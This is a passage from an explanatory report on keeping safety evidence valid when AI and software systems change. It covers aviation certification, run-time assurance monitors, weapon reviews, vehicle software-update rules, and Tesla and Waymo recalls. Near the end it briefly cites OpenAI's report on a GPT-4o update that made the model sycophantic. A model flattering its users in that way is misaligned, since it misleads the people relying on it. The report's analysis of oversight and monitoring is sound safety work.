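Monitoring can miss a decline, so a hospital might also decide in advance how long it will rely on old test results. Srivastava proposes a register that gives each piece of evidence a review date and, where appropriate, an expiry date. Each entry also records the system version tested, the test conditions, who is responsible for the evidence, and which changes would invalidate it. Permission to use the system cannot outlast any evidence it depends on.

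A change can invalidate the evidence early. Under the framework's default rules, if the evidence critically depends on a component, a major change to that component invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a new test, and a small patch requires someone to confirm that the evidence still holds. If the evidence depends on the component only slightly, a patch or minor change has no effect. The rules do not cover the combined effect of many small patches, for which Srivastava suggests that each organisation set its own limit.

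The expiry date has to allow time to collect new evidence. If the X-ray hospital needs four months to see 250 patients with the disease and another six to confirm their diagnoses, a six-month limit would run out before anyone could replace the evidence, so a year would be more realistic. The results of the timing test could stay valid for longer.

Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that regulatory clearances lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would give manufacturers a strong reason to collect diagnoses, which they may otherwise neglect because without them nobody can prove that a tool's performance has declined. But a fixed date could force a hospital to stop using a tool that still works well, or encourage staff to renew the approval without examining the evidence. Srivastava calls the suggested periods illustrative and demonstrates the framework only on an invented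 AI agent that issues refunds. Nobody has yet tested whether expiry dates help hospitals or companies find failures sooner or prevent harm.

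## Certifying learning systems in aviation and defence

Monitoring is harder still when a system keeps learning in use, because the version that produced last month's results no longer exists. European aviation regulators avoid this problem by forbidding online learning in the systems they certify.

### EASA's ban on learning in service

EASA published its first proposed AI rules (NPA 2025-07) on 10 November 2025. EASA says they respond to the AI Act's requirements by setting out what "trustworthy" AI means in aviation. The agency told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers would train a model offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, watch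 for deviations in service and keep traceable records.

In an invented example, 100 aircraft carry a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, and crews report that it often misses runways covered in snow. The aircraft may record images of those runways, but the models on board are not allowed to learn from them. Instead, the manufacturer retrains one model on the ground, tests it, obtains any approval needed and installs it in all 100 aircraft. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, the fleet would soon have 100 different models, and good results from one would be weak evidence about the others. After a crash, investigators would also have to work out what that aircraft's model had learned by then.

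The drawback is that all 100 aircraft will go on failing to detect snowy runways until the update arrives, possibly for a whole winter. The new version could still be worse than the old one at detecting runways in rain, but the manufacturer can test it before passengers fly with it.

The proposal is not yet law. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-related uses. Taken literally, that would exclude most neural networks, whereas EASA would accept them with enough evidence about their data, performance and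 limits.

The draft concept paper of June 2026 extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards for good results. This is compatible with the ban on online learning, because a developer can do all the trial and error in a simulator and then freeze the model. But the evidence is different, because there is no fixed set of labelled images to examine, so the approver also has to judge whether the simulator resembles real flight.

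The paper also covers what EASA calls Level 3 systems. At Level 1, AI assists a person, and at Level 2 it can act while a person oversees it. At Level 3, it may operate with limited or no real-time human intervention (EASA, 2026). An unsigned blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes the paper's idea of delegated oversight, in which an independent system replaces the human overseer. Certifying that system would then be as important as certifying the AI itself.

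### The standard that manufacturers are waiting for

EASA's rules will set out what a manufacturer must achieve, and an industry standard will describe one way to achieve it. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been working on the standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, since 2019. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, a 2025 paper on a chip for running neural networks, regulators are expected to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, so that a manufacturer that follows it will meet the rules.

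According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the standard's first issue will cover only models that developers train offline on labelled examples and that do not adapt in use. Manufacturers will not be able to use it for functions above assurance level C. Aviation assigns these levels according to the harm a failure could do. Level A is for catastrophic failures, level B for hazardous ones and level C for "major" ones, which reduce safety margins or noticeably increase the crew's workload.

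According to the presentation, a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified, or neither. The committee also treats safety in machine learning as a matter of meeting performance thresholds, so a "correct" model will still make some mistakes, but no more than its requirements allow. A retrained model would have to meet the thresholds again.

Work on the standard, ED-324, has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so EASA will probably have guidance on reinforcement learning well before manufacturers have an agreed way to follow it.

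### Major changes, minor changes and MCAS

Under this approach, safety depends heavily on how well the industry controls changes. Aviation has long controlled changes to conventional designs. US rules class a change to a certified design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. European rules make much the same distinction. A manufacturer can usually approve a minor change itself, under a procedure the regulator has accepted, but the regulator generally has to approve a major one. If a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the aircraft needs a new type certificate (the approval of its design).

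Fitting a new cabin reading light of the same weight would normally be a minor change. Retraining the runway camera would rarely count as minor, because it could affect the camera's reliability.

This classification compares a proposed design with one the regulator has already certified. It helps less when a function expands during development, as one did on the Boeing 737 MAX. The function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), was ordinary software that did not learn. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

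MCAS was originally designed to act only at high speed, when the wing's angle to the airflow and the g-force were both unusually high, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it in ordinary flight. It could also act again after the pilots had corrected it, and two uncorrected activations would move the stabiliser about as far as it could go.

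Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and react quickly. It kept that rating after expanding the system, which made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing had not given the FAA any certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. False readings from a single sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

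Some of the regulator's staff knew about the change to MCAS, but the process did not get that information to the colleagues who needed it. An impact analysis against the original design would have shown that the limit had more than quadrupled and that one of the two triggering conditions had been removed. Those findings should have led to a review of the hazard rating, the choice of sensors and the training. The case also shows a weakness in ED-324's limit on criticality. A "major" failure corresponds to level C, so a manufacturer that underrated the hazard of a learned function, as Boeing did with MCAS, could still use the standard for that function.

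After the crashes, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors, act only once each time the wing's angle became too high, and never push harder than pilots could counteract by pulling on the control column. The new limits restrict what MCAS can do even if its other logic is wrong. Engineers have tried a similar approach with controllers that adapt in flight.

### Early flights with adaptive control

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew in the 1960s. It had to work both in dense air and at the edge of space, where control surfaces have almost no effect. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system, the MH-96, that continually adjusted its gain, which is how far it moved the control surfaces for a given error. It raised the gain until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it a little.

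On 15 November 1967, on that aircraft's 65th flight, an electrical disturbance affected the controls, and the pilot, Michael Adams, drifted off heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He recovered from the spin, but the adaptive system began to oscillate. The aircraft needed much less gain as it descended into thicker air, but the oscillation kept the system from reducing the gain. The swings in pitch grew until the aircraft broke up, and Adams died.

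Investigators attributed the original loss of control largely to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, but the adaptive system then prevented a recovery that might otherwise have been possible. The 64 earlier flights could not have ruled out such a failure. By the rule of three, they show with 95% confidence only that the chance of losing the aircraft was below about 5% per flight, and few of them had put the system in such an extreme situation.

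NASA returned to adaptive control decades later with more safeguards. In the 2000s it flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that adjusted the controls during flight. Software limited the network's commands, and the aircraft could revert to its conventional control system. In one set of tests, engineers locked one tail surface to simulate damage. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch. In roll, however, the pilot and the control system tended to overcorrect for each other, which made the aircraft rock from side to side.

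In later flights on a modified F/A-18, NASA compared much simpler adaptive designs. The simplest had one adjustable number for pitch and one for roll. Engineers can study every possible value of two numbers far more easily than they can study a whole network. These flights show that an aircraft can fly safely with an adaptive controller under test conditions, with a trained pilot and a conventional system ready to take over, but they are weak evidence that such controllers would be safe on thousands of airliners flying every day for years.

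### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance generalises this sort of protection. A learned or adaptive component controls the system as long as an independent monitor finds that it is safe to continue, and otherwise a simpler backup takes over. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while the system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It therefore suits a component that changes often.

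Suppose a delivery drone flies at a steady 20 metres per second towards an airport boundary it must not cross. A learned controller sets the drone's route and may go on learning.

First, the monitor measures the drone's position and speed, using sensors and software that do not depend on the learned controller. It then works out whether the backup could still stop the drone in time. The backup is a short program that brakes in a straight line and hovers, which engineers have verified by conventional methods. If the drone's speed is *v*, the monitor and switch take up to *t* seconds to react, the brakes slow the drone by *a* metres per second every second, and *m* is a margin for errors in position, the switching distance is

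*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

With *v* = 20, *t* = 0.3, *a* = 4 and *m* = 4, this gives 6 + 50 + 4, or 60 metres. If the drone is 60 metres from the boundary and still approaching, the monitor switches control to the backup. The learned controller gets control back only when the drone is well clear, for example 80 metres away, so that control does not keep switching between the two near the 60-metre threshold.

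More complicated vehicles need a more complicated switching rule. Zheng and colleagues recommend real-time reachability analysis, in which the monitor calculates where the vehicle could go in the next few seconds and checks whether any of those positions is unsafe. They point out that the backup does not have to do the learned controller's job. The drone's backup cannot deliver a parcel, so it can be simple enough to verify.

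The proof about the monitor, the rule and the backup stays valid when the learned controller changes, as it does for the robot in the nuclear store. Engineers can also use the monitor's log as a warning. If the backup normally takes over on two flights in 1,000 and that rises to 20 in 1,000, the controller or its surroundings have probably changed, even if every drone stopped in time.

### What a monitor cannot guarantee

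The drone's guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are accurate. If a strong tailwind reduces its braking from 4 to 3, the drone travels 6 metres during the reaction time and about 67 more while braking. It would cross the boundary by about 13 metres even though the monitor, rule and backup all worked as designed. Engineers could base the rule on the worst wind they expect, but the backup would then take over more often in calm weather, when nothing was wrong.

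The monitor also needs information independent of the component it checks. If both rely on the same camera, dirt on the lens can cause errors in both at once. Adding another copy of the same software does not help, because copies remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). Using different algorithms or kinds of sensor makes a shared failure less likely. *GURU* mentions similar experience in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault that affects every identical copy.

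A monitor protects only against the dangers its designers have defined. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing filters check immediate safety, such as avoiding a collision, and not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. The drone's controller could learn a route that never approaches the boundary but uses so much battery that the drone cannot get home. Some failures have no simple definition. No short program can recognise a disease that the X-ray tool missed, because it would have to read X-rays better than the tool does. Run-time assurance therefore works best where sensors can measure the danger directly, as with distance, speed or temperature.

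A safe action must also be available. A drone can hover, but an airliner just above the runway cannot stop, and the safest action may depend on its speed, height and the other traffic. A backup that takes over when it shouldn't can itself be dangerous, as MCAS was when it acted on a false reading.

For these reasons, a monitor cannot replace the rest of certification. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that no single method is enough for functions at every level of criticality. Run-time monitoring, mathematical proof and restrictions on the design each meet only some of the objectives. EASA's statement on online learning makes no exception for components with a monitor. This position is reasonable for airliners at present, but a well-tested monitor could justify letting a small drone's controller adapt when the drone flies over empty land.

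### The UK's military guidance

British military aviation comes close to drawing that distinction. The Military Aviation Authority's notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (October 2025) gives guidance on AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It recommends that early applications of machine learning use models that stay fixed after training, within defined operating conditions. It also suggests safety monitors, built with traditional techniques, to limit what the whole system can do.

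The notice does not ban adaptive systems, but it warns that using them for safety-related functions would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them. For uncrewed aircraft that do not need full certification, it says an adaptive system is likely to leave a gap in the safety evidence. The operator may have to compensate with a safety net, a manual override, a kill switch or restrictions on where the aircraft flies.

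Under the notice, anyone proposing AI for a certified military aircraft should raise a formal review item and agree the approach with the authority. The notice also calls for continuing monitoring for counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system is less safe than its safety case claims. Looking for counter-evidence is useful because people who run a system tend to notice evidence that it works. But the notice sets no threshold at which counter-evidence would require a new approval.

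### Re-authorisation in US defence software

A similar gap appears in the United States. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Department of Defense's main process for buying software. They followed two hypothetical programmes through the pathway's planning documents. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. If the guidance was adequate for the flight planner but not for the targeting system, the AI was probably the reason.

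The study rated the guidance on data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight as explicit, partial or absent. "Partial" meant that relevant guidance existed but lacked the detail or triggers a programme would need to manage the risk consistently. For the targeting system, the study rated the guidance on testing as explicit and the guidance on the other four subjects as partial. For the flight planner, the guidance was generally sufficient.

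Lifecycle management includes deciding when a changed system needs re-authorisation. Lugo and Davis found support for monitoring, rollback and performance standards for new versions, mostly in a 2025 White House memorandum on buying AI. They found no clear rule on how much drift should trigger retraining or which model changes require re-authorisation. Programme staff might therefore treat a replacement model as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs. Lugo and Davis recommend that each programme's support plan define the triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and re-authorisation.

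One analyst did all the rating, because only one of the two authors had direct experience of defence acquisition. Another expert might have rated some subjects differently. The study covers written guidance for the planning phase, so a real programme could do better or worse than the documents suggest. The "partial" rating may be generous, because a real targeting programme might not have to follow the White House memorandum. The memorandum exempts national security systems, which under US law include systems integral to weapons.

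### When a weapon that learns needs a new legal review

Weapons also need a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2006 guide to these reviews, interprets the requirement broadly to include weapons that are modified after passing a review.

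The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires new testing when a system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. It also calls for senior officials to review a system again if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings differ substantially from those they approved, though it leaves "substantially" to judgement. Lugo and Davis were looking for this kind of trigger, but they do not list the directive among their main documents.

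If every modification requires a new legal review, a weapon that adjusts its weights after each flight needs one after each flight, which amounts to a ban on online learning. A narrower test would require review only for changes to what the weapon does, but this could miss changes that matter to civilians. Suppose reviewers approve a weapon that attacks armoured vehicles and mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a target. After months of learning in the field, it mistakes five in 1,000. It still attacks armoured vehicles, but an approval based on the old error rate now understates the danger to civilians.

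A state could instead approve a range of behaviour in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans, and require a new review if the error rate left that range. This would be the best solution if anyone could measure the error rate reliably. In war, the military may never learn whether a destroyed vehicle was civilian, and an enemy may be trying to deceive the system. The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that keeps learning after its review would often fit that description. The United States has argued that existing law and national reviews are enough. But states rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot check how states assess learning.

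Freezing the model between reviews would avoid much of the dispute. Forces could collect data in the field, retrain the model at a base, and have testers and lawyers examine each release, much as EASA proposes for aircraft. This process could be too slow, because an enemy can change its camouflage or jamming in days. A military that expects to send out urgent updates should therefore agree in peacetime which tests an update must pass and who can refuse to release it.

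## Approving software updates to automated vehicles

Carmakers can already send software updates, including urgent ones, over the internet to every car they have sold, and much of the fleet may be running the new software within days. An update may change how a car steers, brakes or recognises a pedestrian, years after the car left the factory. A company that owns its fleet, as many robotaxi companies do, can install updates without waiting for individual owners to accept them.

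### How UN Regulation 156 works

Under a 1958 UN agreement, a national authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the other member countries accept that approval. Separate regulations cover steering, braking and other systems. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers later changes to the software. It came into force on 22 January 2021. The European Union made it compulsory for new types of car in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024. The software company itemis points out that the regulation applies to updates in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

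The maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system. An authority checks that the maker can identify every software version in an approved system, work out which other systems an update might affect, and confirm that the update is compatible with the cars receiving it. The authority also looks at how the maker tests its software and protects it from tampering. The certificate lasts up to three years. It covers the maker's procedures and does not establish that any particular update is safe. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, names ISO 24089 as the closest standard for makers to follow.

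The next requirement is a software identification number, the RXSWIN, which links the software to a type approval. The X stands for the regulation's number, so the identifier for steering software, which comes under Regulation 79, begins with RX79, as the testing company UL Solutions explains. An inspector can read the identifier electronically and compare it with the approval record. UL Solutions recommends a unique identifier for each software version, but the regulation requires a new one only when a change leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same identifier may therefore run slightly different software, and the inspector needs the maker's records to see which versions it covers.

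Before releasing an update, the maker must record whether the update affects an approved system, adds or alters functions compared with the approved car, or affects anything else the car needs to operate safely. Suppose a maker retrains a camera network to recognise worn lane markings so that the car steers better, and the same network detects pedestrians for emergency braking. The maker must also record whether the update affects the braking, which has its own approval under Regulation 152.

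If an update affects an approval, the maker must take it to the authority, which may accept that the car still complies, ask for more tests, or require a new approval. Otherwise the maker can release the update without the authority seeing it first. Because the maker initially judges whether an update affects an approval, an overconfident engineer could keep a significant change from the authority, although the authority can inspect the records later.

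The last group of requirements concerns installation. The car must verify that the update is genuine and have enough power to finish installing it. The maker must tell the user what the update is for, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. If installing the update while driving would be unsafe, the car must prevent driving until the installation has finished. If a sensor needs recalibrating afterwards, a skilled person must be present or in control of the process. If an over-the-air installation fails, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state, but this rule does not cover new software that installs successfully and then drives badly.

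Cars already on the road raise a further difficulty because national registration law also applies to them. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called on countries to align their laws so that makers could supply approval-relevant updates after registration. The revised "01 series" of the regulation deals with part of this problem. One working paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets it as requiring an identification number for every approval that the maker reassesses when updating registered cars, unless the maker plans no updates to that system.

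### The new UN rules on automated driving

Regulation 156 can establish that a maker handled an update properly, but it does not define good driving. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for systems that drive without human supervision (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules comprise two texts with the same technical requirements. One is a global technical regulation, which countries can incorporate into their own law whether or not they use type approval. The other, Regulation 185, provides for type approval that other member countries recognise.

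Regulation 185 is not yet in force, although *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the cybersecurity company AUTOCRYPT, describes it as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot apply before the end of January 2027.

Under the new rules, an automated system must drive at least as safely as a competent human within its declared operating conditions. The maker has to support this claim with a safety case, an audited safety management system, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The maker must also monitor the vehicles in service. These obligations should reveal some bad updates that a one-off driving test would miss.

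The rules are less clear about when an update needs new evidence. UN vehicle regulations normally require a manufacturer to notify the authority of changes to an approved type, and Regulation 156 sets out the procedure for software. But a May 2026 document listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects the UN's expert group still has to work on. Until the group agrees on thresholds, one authority might demand new road tests for a retrained model while another accepts a simulation. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer would have a reason to apply to the more lenient authority. The document also lists a review of mutual recognition, so the group may deal with both problems together.

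### The American, British and Chinese regimes

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, rather than obtaining type approval. These standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. Manufacturers do not need federal permission to release an update. If a manufacturer or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) finds a safety defect, the manufacturer must carry out a recall and repair the vehicles free of charge. A software update can be the whole repair. If NHTSA doubts that the repair worked, it can open an investigation called a recall query.

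NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. In July 2026 the agency asked for comments on topics for a new version, including safety cases and remote assistance, and it will accept comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also asked for views on the draft UN rules to help decide the US position (NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*).

Britain uses type approval but adds a second stage, authorisation, for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for making sure it still meets that test. The government can demand information, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw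 the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime.

A British company could therefore complete all the paperwork for an update and still breach its duty if the updated car drove unsafely. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened the country's rules in a joint notice. Makers must file over-the-air updates with the ministry before releasing them. If an update changes technical parameters covered by the vehicle's approval, the maker must have the approval amended. Updates to automated-driving functions need permission. An update that corrects a safety defect counts as a recall, and the maker must file a recall plan with the market regulator. Makers may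 not use updates to conceal defects. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and has much in common with Regulation 156.

| Regime | Before an update | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| UN type approval | The maker assesses the effect and consults the authority if it touches an approval | The authority can inspect records and withdraw approval |
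| United States | The manufacturer decides alone | NHTSA can investigate, seek a recall and question the repair |
| Britain, under the 2024 Act | Type approval rules apply, with further detail to come | The company must keep the vehicle safe and legal, or risk fines and suspension |
| China | The maker files every update and needs permission for some | The market regulator oversees recalls |

The American system lets a company repair a dangerous fault without waiting for official approval, but it also leaves the public dependent on the company's own tests until something goes wrong. Two American recalls show how hard it can be to tell whether a repair worked.

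### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control, and the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA investigated crashes in which drivers appeared to have misused it, and found at least 13 that were fatal. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 vehicles, with an over-the-air update as the remedy.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes to Autopilot. Tesla made the attention warnings larger on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and applied stricter checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting that switched off cruise control when the driver overrode the automatic steering. Without it, a driver could cancel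 the steering by accident and not realise that the car was still maintaining its speed but no longer steering itself.

Tesla and NHTSA described the defect differently. NHTSA concluded in its *EA22002 Close Resume* that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient, and said this agreed with Tesla's recall filing. But according to Electrek (2024), Tesla made clear in that filing that it did not accept NHTSA's findings, although it agreed to add the warnings.

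On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the update was adequate. It had found 20 crashes in vehicles that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost control on a slippery road. The other five involved drivers who had accidentally cancelled the steering, which is the problem the optional setting was meant to address. That setting was off by default on cars that received the update in the field, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while moving.

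NHTSA also tested the old and new software with the driver-monitoring camera covered, and its engineers could detect no difference in when the warnings began. After the recall, Tesla changed the sensitivity of one of the new checks and released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) says the agency would examine why Tesla had left those updates out of the recall.

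Better warnings could reduce crashes without preventing all of them, so the 20 crashes do not prove that the recall failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separated into cars with and without the update. Even with these figures, NHTSA would need many crashes to measure the effect. With equal mileage before and after the update, and the 5% error and 80% power used for the X-ray tool, detecting a halving of the crash rate takes about 54 crashes in total, and detecting a reduction of a quarter takes about 300. Tesla's separate updates make the comparison harder, since they might have prevented some of the same crashes.

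NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the update had reached 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8%, by January 2026. That is an excellent distribution rate, but it doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention. The recall query appears to still be open more than two and a half years after it began.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights flash or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it before the bus had finished its stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August.

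Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. When a Waymo car was stopped, the combination of the old feature and the new predictions sometimes produced a decision that the car was in a bus's way and should move, a danger that an engineer would not have seen by examining either piece of software alone.

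| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known incident, by Waymo's account |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
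| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car with the fix passes a school bus in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles |

The fix made the software prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. The fix had been on every affected car for more than three weeks when Waymo filed the recall.

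Austin's school district complained in a letter of 20 November that five incidents had occurred after Waymo told it on 5 November that updates were in place, Quartz reports. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. But the incidents continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

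The incident on 12 January had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), states that the car stopped and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. The November fix may have fully corrected the original fault and still left the car able to pass a bus on a remote assistant's mistaken advice, with the same danger to children. A safety case for the fix therefore needed to cover the remote assistants as well as the driving software.

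Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that when NHTSA opened its recall query in November 2026, it said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. That majority alone does not show that the software fix failed, because the periods before and after the fix may differ in length. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the eight school months after it, 60% would have come afterwards, even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to fewer than 4. If the fleet also grew, the rate per vehicle would have fallen even further. NHTSA has kept the real total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates.

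In a reply quoted in the same post, Waymo said it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because schools are closed for much of the summer and a car can pass a bus without being cited. NHTSA's query is still open, and the agency has not found that the fix failed.

### Repairing a whole fleet, or breaking it

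Waymo finished installing the fix 18 days after deciding on it, whereas recalls that require a workshop visit commonly leave a quarter or more of the vehicles unrepaired because owners never bring them in. Waymo has continued to use software recalls for newly discovered problems. In May 2026 it filed one because its cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, and by then every affected car already had an interim remedy (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026)).

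However, the school bus fault also arrived in an update, and spread through the fleet before anyone noticed it. Human drivers make this mistake too, and five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. But an error in shared software can affect thousands of cars at once, whereas one driver's bad habit does not spread to other drivers within a week.

Staged release limits the number of cars exposed to a new fault, but it can easily miss a rare one. In October 2025 NHTSA reported that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week. That is about 16 million miles in the eight weeks from the first known incident to the end of the repair, a period with 12 citations. At that citation rate, a million-mile trial of the August release would have had a 47% chance of producing none. Simulated encounters with stopped buses would have been a much more efficient test. Waymo could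 run thousands of them before every release, including releases that were not supposed to change how the car treats buses.

The best rule would treat urgent repairs differently from new features, because delaying a repair can leave a known danger on the road. Holding back a new feature for a month while an authority examines it rarely hurts anyone. A company should be able to release an urgent repair quickly, provided it tests the repair against the fault, keeps the old version available and restricts use of the cars until it has evidence that the repair works.

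Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off times until its cars obeyed the law, and Waymo refused. Its chief safety officer told Axios, in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, so replacing them with human drivers could increase the overall danger. But Waymo could have avoided streets near school bus stops for a few hours a day and carried on elsewhere. It would have made fewer journeys but had time to test the fix.

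Recall filings should also state how the company will measure success. For Waymo, a useful figure would be the fraction of encounters with stopped buses in which its cars wrongly passed the bus, calculated for each software version. If the repaired cars met 3,000 stopped buses and waited properly for all of them, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that they fail less than about once in 1,000 encounters. NHTSA could set the required number when a company files its recall and keep the recall open until the company reaches it.

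## Managing updates to general-purpose AI models

A company can test whether a repair makes its robotaxis respond correctly to stopped school buses, because everyone agrees what a car should do near one. A general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single job to test. The same model may write software, summarise a patient's records and comfort someone after a bereavement. Defining an assured envelope normally starts with a purpose, but customers choose the purposes of these models, often long after release.

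These models also change often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so an update can reach a very large number of people within two days. It may also change how other companies' products built on the model behave, even though those companies have changed nothing.

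### Changed behaviour and lost ability

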